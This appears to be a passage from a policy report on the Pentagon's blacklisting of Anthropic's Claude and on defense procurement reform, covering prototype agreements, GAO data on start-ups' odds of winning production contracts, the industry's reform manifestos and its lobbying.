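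In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and the company refused a day early, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which drew on a later court opinion. On March 3 he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude it from its own and its contractors' systems. The department then ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Claude was reportedly still helping with targeting in Iran when the forum met three weeks later. Angell noted in *Silicon Valley and D.C. Are United on the Future of Tech* (2026) that Anthropic was absent from the event.

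Stephens devoted much of his forum speech to the issue. He accepted that companies may decline to work with the government, but said that if the government gave in to "the demands of tech", the country's character would change irreversibly. The democratic principle behind this is sound, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board. But it fits Anthropic poorly, because the company was selling to the military on conditions, and the military was free to buy elsewhere.

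Stephens also undercut his own position by saying in the same speech that the federal government "has abandoned its post" and that its rules for new technology are often obsolete by the time they take effect. If Congress is that slow, "any lawful use" permits much that lawmakers have never considered. At a Reagan Institute event that month, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, called for Congress to set clear standards for where the military may use AI in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, according to the Reagan Foundation's *Program and Panel Summaries*. He also warned that the best companies would refuse to work with a heavy-handed government.

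Karp made a different argument at the American Dynamism Summit in early March. He predicted that if AI companies destroyed white-collar jobs and also refused to serve the military, politicians on both left and right would support nationalizing them. This warning is about political risk and doesn't show that Anthropic's limits were wrong. Karp also had a business reason to want the dispute over. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*, explained that Palantir's platform relied on Claude and that a ban could force the company to rebuild parts of it around other models.

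Others at the forum thought the Pentagon had gone too far. An executive whose company makes technology for AI data centers called the blacklisting "ridiculous". An executive at a venture firm that invests in defense said companies were keeping their criticism quiet to protect their good relations with the Trump administration. Both spoke anonymously to Responsible Statecraft, so it is impossible to judge how many people shared their view, but the venture executive's explanation suggests that the industry agreed with the Pentagon less than its public support implied.

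Anthropic's limits were narrower than the debate over them. If a person approved the Minab strike, as Petraeus believes, Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would not have prevented it. Human approval is also a weak safeguard when the person relies on the same faulty data as the machine.

Courts have so far reached conflicting results. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk and accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk.

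On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* He noted that the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

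## What changes to Pentagon buying did speakers want, and what happened?

Speakers at the 2025 forum wanted the Pentagon to order finished products from new companies sooner, in larger quantities and with less paperwork. The Trump administration and Congress have since changed procurement (how the Pentagon decides what it needs, chooses sellers and pays) largely as the speakers had asked, although the main proposals were already circulating before the forum met. A few companies have won very large agreements, but most defense start-ups are still waiting for a production contract.

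### From requirement to production contract

A conventional purchase begins with a requirement, a document in which one of the armed services sets out what a new weapon must do. For years a Pentagon-wide process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, fixed requirements in fine detail before anyone could buy or build. The service also needs money, and Palantir's Sankar (2025) said in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* that planning for it takes about two years. Companies then build and test prototypes, and the winner gets a production contract.

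A prototype agreement avoids much of this. Most federal procurement rules don't apply to it, so officials and the company negotiate the terms from scratch. The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon set up in Silicon Valley in 2015, uses such agreements to buy commercial technology. A company can apply with five pages or 15 slides. The unit aims to sign within 60 to 90 days, but 85% of its awards from fiscal 2016 to 2023 took longer, according to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.)

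Congress made these agreements much more valuable in its defense act for 2016, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. The act let the Pentagon move a successful prototype into production without holding another competition, provided that companies had competed for the prototype agreement.

Many start-ups still stall at that point. A prototype may work, but the office that wants it has to find money in later budgets to buy it in quantity. The Navy had two successful prototypes of a small underwater drone in 2019. One reached a production contract in 2023, and the other had none by the end of that fiscal year. A company has to keep paying its engineers during the gap between prototype and production, which the industry calls the valley of death.

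Accounting rules can also make it harder to move a program to a standard contract. Two Army programs had trouble doing so because newer suppliers lacked the cost-accounting systems the government requires, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). In one case, the prime contractor dealt with the problem by buying the supplier.

### What are the odds?

The Defense Innovation Unit signed 450 prototype agreements from fiscal 2016 to 2023, and 62 of them (14%) led to production. The unit also reported a rate of 51%, which GAO explains as the share of projects with at least one completed prototype agreement that went on to production. In its summary, GAO shortens this to 51% of completed prototypes.

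Neither figure is a good estimate of a start-up's chances. Some of the 450 agreements were still running, so 14% is too low. But one project can involve several competing companies (a space communications project had nine agreements), and the project seems to count as a success if any of them reaches production, so 51% is too high for a single company. Both rates cover only this one unit.

The difference matters a great deal to an investor. Suppose a company spends $50 million of its own money on a prototype and gets nothing if the Pentagon doesn't order it. To break even on average, its profit from an order must equal $50 million divided by the chance of winning that order. That is about $357 million at 14% and $98 million at 51%. At a 10% profit margin, the company would need orders of roughly $3.6 billion or $980 million.

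Few of the unit's projects could have supported such a bet. Their production awards had a combined ceiling of just over $5.5 billion, or about $89 million for each of the 62 successful agreements. The government committed far less to the prototypes, about $1.7 billion for all 450, or an average of $3.8 million each. A small software company may do well on those terms, but a company that develops a missile or a combat drone with private money needs a much larger order at the end.

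### What the speakers proposed

Anduril's Schimpf wanted the Pentagon to attract investment by placing orders. "If you buy things, capital will flow into defense," he told the 2025 forum, according to Confino. A large early order would raise the payoff, and a record of such orders would make investors more confident about the next product. Schimpf said Anduril had "just written off" developing new air-to-air missiles, for example, because it believed the Pentagon had committed to other suppliers and might not buy one from Anduril in 20 years.

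Anduril still won some missile contracts from the Pentagon. Its strategy chief, Christian Brose, discussed the new contracts on Fox News in May 2026.

Like Boyle's call for "big winners", this proposal depends on officials ordering the right product. Schimpf had given a better version in testimony to a House subcommittee (*Statement of Brian Schimpf*, 2023). He called for "bake-offs" in which officials test working products against each other. The winner would get a substantial contract at once, and the Pentagon would often reopen large programs to competition, making it harder for winners to become entrenched.

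Sankar was more concerned with the buyer. He called the Pentagon a monopsony, the only customer in its market, and argued that suppliers end up serving its habits instead of improving their products. He proposed putting several program managers in charge of the same project. He said they would behave like "hyper-competitive Americans trying to murder each other," and the one with the best result would get the contract.

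Sankar's plan has a precedent in the early Cold War, when the Army, Navy and Air Force competed to build long-range ballistic missiles. He credits the rivalry with faster and cheaper results. His plan would mean paying for some work twice, which he regards as insurance against failure. It would only partly offset the effects of a single buyer, since the rival managers would still depend on the same budget and superiors. He would go further by giving the commands that run military operations about 5% of the budget to buy equipment themselves, so a company that one service had rejected could try another customer.

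Emil Michael, then a nominee, wanted the Pentagon to choose more existing commercial products over "bespoke" ones. Other customers have already paid for much of a commercial product's development, and it is ready sooner. Buying commercial products works well for software, cameras and small drones, but not for air-to-air missiles, which have no civilian market. Michael also thought the Pentagon put too much effort into reducing risk and too little into saving time.

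The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued that "failure doesn't matter" because what counts is the size of the successes. That is sound advice for a fund with dozens of small investments, and the Pentagon could apply it to cheap prototypes. But it is poor advice for weapons already in use, because another program's success doesn't help soldiers whose air defenses fail.

### Two manifestos

Much of this came from two documents the companies had already published. Anduril published *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* in 2022, the year of the first forum dinner. It traces the Pentagon's troubles to the planning and budgeting system that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced in the 1960s, according to Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022). Anduril recommended awarding major contracts to software companies, choosing winners by performance instead of written proposals,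 and loosening contract timelines to help companies cross the "valley of death" between prototype and production.

Sankar published *The Defense Reformation* in October 2024 and attached it to his Senate testimony the following January. Its 18 "theses" are broader and angrier. He attacks cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a company's expenses and add a fee, because they give it little reason to work faster or spend less. He wants officials to be able to move money between projects in two months instead of two years. He also writes that "the only requirement is winning," but engineers still need specific requirements, such as a missile's range.

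Both documents call for companies to risk more of their own capital, and both would help their authors' businesses. The clearest example of that benefit is Anduril's proposal on data rights, which would let companies keep more control of the software they sell to small programs. That makes the work more attractive to companies, but it can leave the military dependent on the seller for later changes.

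Acquisition Talk praised Anduril's criticism of McNamara's system but said the company had missed the obvious remedy, which was to give officials flexible funds for a group of related projects. That idea later became central to the government's reforms.

### What the government changed

In March 2025 Hegseth told the Pentagon to buy software through flexible agreements by default. In April President Trump ordered it to prefer such agreements more widely and to look for commercial products before custom ones. Mike Waltz, then national security adviser, told the forum at the end of April that the administration was "all gas, no brakes" on reform.

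Hegseth announced a larger overhaul on November 7, 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, referring to the danger of sending troops to fight without the equipment they need. According to The Cipher Brief's summary, the plan favors commercial products and an "85% solution", a product that does most of the job now and improves later. It calls for at least two qualified suppliers of critical components and keeps program leaders in their posts longer, which Sankar had also urged. Hegseth has also abolished the old requirements system. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process*, predicted that the plan would make room for newcomers but would not fix weak supply chains or existing monopolies.

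Congress considered two reform bills, the House's SPEED Act and the FoRGED Act from Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The annual defense policy law that Trump signed in December 2025 included parts of both. Its most important change for start-ups made senior buyers responsible for portfolios of related projects instead of single programs. If one project fails, they can more easily move its money to another that is ready for production.

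Michael has since taken office and promotes government help with production costs, including low-cost loans from the Office of Strategic Capital, according to GovConWire.

The Pentagon has also changed how it buys AI. In early 2026, Hegseth directed officials to work toward an "AI-first" force and acquire the newest systems faster, on terms that led to the dispute with Anthropic. The department made Palantir's Maven a program of record, which gives it a long-term place in the budget. Most start-ups in the valley of death are hoping for that status. In the spring, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others signed agreements to provide AI on classified networks.

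The largest deal for a defense start-up came in March 2026, when the Army signed an agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. That figure is a limit on what the Army can order, and actual orders can fall far short of such limits. The Army once agreed to buy up to $21.9 billion of augmented-reality headsets from Microsoft, but scaled back the program after technical problems and delays. By April 2025 it had committed about $1.4 billion, or 6% of the limit.

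### How much business do start-ups get?

A hundred leading national security start-ups won $4.3 billion in federal awards in fiscal 2025, according to a ranking by the Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry organization. *A Tale of Two Markets* (FitzGerald, 2026) compares this with the more than $450 billion that the Pentagon commits to contracts each year. The start-ups' share is about 1%, while the five largest prime contractors received 30% in 2024.

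The comparison is rough. The $4.3 billion covers the whole federal government, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026), so the Pentagon's share must be smaller. But the ranking covers privately held companies, so it leaves out Palantir, which went public in 2020. The total had grown 22% in a year, though from a low base.

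It also provides little evidence about the reforms, since fiscal 2025 ended in September, before Hegseth's overhaul and the Army's agreement with Anduril. More recent signs are mixed. The Ronald Reagan Institute (2026) raised its grade for the Pentagon's clarity as a customer by two letters. But FitzGerald wrote in late October 2026 that production contracts "remain as elusive as ever". He described two separate markets, one for the few companies with regular production revenue and another for the many that depend on prototypes and pilot projects.

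More flexible agreements don't necessarily mean more business for newcomers. The Pentagon committed $62.9 billion through these agreements from fiscal 2021 to 2024, and Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman received $5.8 billion of that directly. Nearly all the money went to agreements reported to have significant participation by a company counted as new to defense work, a category that includes Microsoft. The Pentagon doesn't know how much those companies were paid.

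The government has expanded its use of flexible agreements, but the Pentagon also does not know how often its prototypes succeed and cannot measure whether the agreements deliver weapons. In fiscal 2024 it committed more than $16 billion to prototype agreements and $2 billion to flexible agreements for production. The $2 billion excludes prototypes that moved to standard contracts, which the department does not track reliably. When officials compiled a list of such contracts for 2023, GAO found that only seven of the 48 entries belonged on it.

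### Does speed weaken testing and price checks?

Responsible Statecraft complained that Trump's orders put speed ahead of testing. Testing may have kept the Army from buying howitzers that didn't work. The Army used a prototype agreement to develop a longer-range gun, but tests showed that the barrel and turret could not withstand repeated firing, and it canceled the program in 2023, before mass production. GAO blamed the failure on immature technology, not the type of agreement.

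One proposal in the FoRGED bill would have made that kind of mistake more likely. As introduced, the bill would let officials use a flexible agreement to produce new or proven technology without first completing a prototype under such an agreement. Contracting officials told GAO that this might attract more newcomers but would need careful vetting, because there would be no prototype phase to expose faults.

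The evidence on price is weaker. Under a standard contract, officials can often require a company to document its costs. One official who had managed a flexible production agreement thought the government would have got a better price with a standard contract, and other officials seem to share the concern. GAO studied 18 weapons programs, which were not a representative sample. Ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for production, and officials cited better information about costs among the reasons.

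Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon procurement under President Obama, encouraged flexible agreements in some cases. But he told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they are a perfect way to make sweetheart deals, and that a badly written one makes it hard to hold a contractor to account. The risk grows when the Pentagon moves a prototype into production without a new competition, because it can lose both competing bids and detailed cost data.

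Reformers reply that the slow system has also produced plenty of expensive failures. A paper from the Office of Senator Wicker argues that in emergencies, when officials set the usual process aside, projects are "completed better, cheaper, and faster." Its examples include the armored trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan to protect troops from roadside bombs. It contrasts them with peacetime failures such as the Army's Future Combat Systems. Sankar adds that SpaceX developed a rocket for $400 million, although NASA had estimated $4 billion.

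These examples are strong, but the reformers chose them. A wartime program has an urgent and well-understood need, generous funding and the attention of senior leaders, and most programs have none of these. SpaceX had both commercial and government customers, so a mistake could have lost it business elsewhere. A company that sells only to the Pentagon faces less of that pressure, which makes cost information more useful.

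The faster agreements also save less time than their supporters suggest. One official said companies took one to two months to submit proposals for a flexible agreement, compared with three to six months for a standard contract, but the Navy's underwater drone waited four years for production. Moving money quickly within a portfolio probably helps a start-up that is running out of cash more than signing the first agreement sooner, and it doesn't require officials to give up tests or cost data.

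Flexible agreements also require skilled people to write them. Some officials told GAO they had already refused requests for production agreements because they lacked experienced staff, and others warned that workforce cuts would worsen the shortage.

### Did the forum bring these changes about?

Helberg and Asparouhov have claimed that bills began at the forum. The TikTok law is the best-known example of the group's influence, but it does not concern Pentagon buying.

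The dates make it hard to give the forum much credit for procurement reform. Anduril had published its program by mid-2022, and Schimpf presented the main points to Congress in September 2023. Wicker had already introduced FoRGED when Sankar praised it in January 2025. Trump signed his April orders before that year's forum, where Waltz defended a policy already in place. The earlier dinners may still have helped. Mike Gallagher, who joined the dinner circle, chaired the subcommittee that heard Schimpf, but anything the two men discussed over dinner is not public.

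The broader effort to change Pentagon buying is decades old. President Clinton signed a law in the 1990s requiring the Pentagon to look for commercial products first, and Palantir used it to sue the Army successfully in 2016. Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, declared war on Pentagon bureaucracy on September 10, 2001, the day before the terrorist attacks changed his priorities. Spending through flexible prototype and production agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to almost $17 billion in 2021, partly because of the pandemic. That growth came before the forum's first dinner, and by 2024 spending had risen only to about $18 billion.

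The war in Ukraine then strengthened the case for faster manufacturing more than any panel had. By Sankar's account, it consumed ten years' production of munitions in ten weeks. Trump's election later put people from the industry in charge of the changes. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, came from Scale AI.

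Nine AI companies with Pentagon business also increased their defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million a year over a decade, according to the Bulletin. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees increased their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon by about 60%. The prime contractors still spend far more. The Bulletin picked companies that had recent AI awards or large stakes in firms that did, so the figures can't show that lobbying won the business.

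After Trump's victory, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired three lobbying firms, including the Trump-connected Miller Strategies, to work on AI and other issues. An investor at the 2025 forum told Responsible Statecraft that lobbying was "a key conduit to get things done". House Speaker Mike Johnson promised that year's audience that they would always have a "welcome mat" at the Capitol. The forum probably made such access easier to get, but its guests were also hiring lobbyists to get it, so the forum's own effect is hard to isolate.
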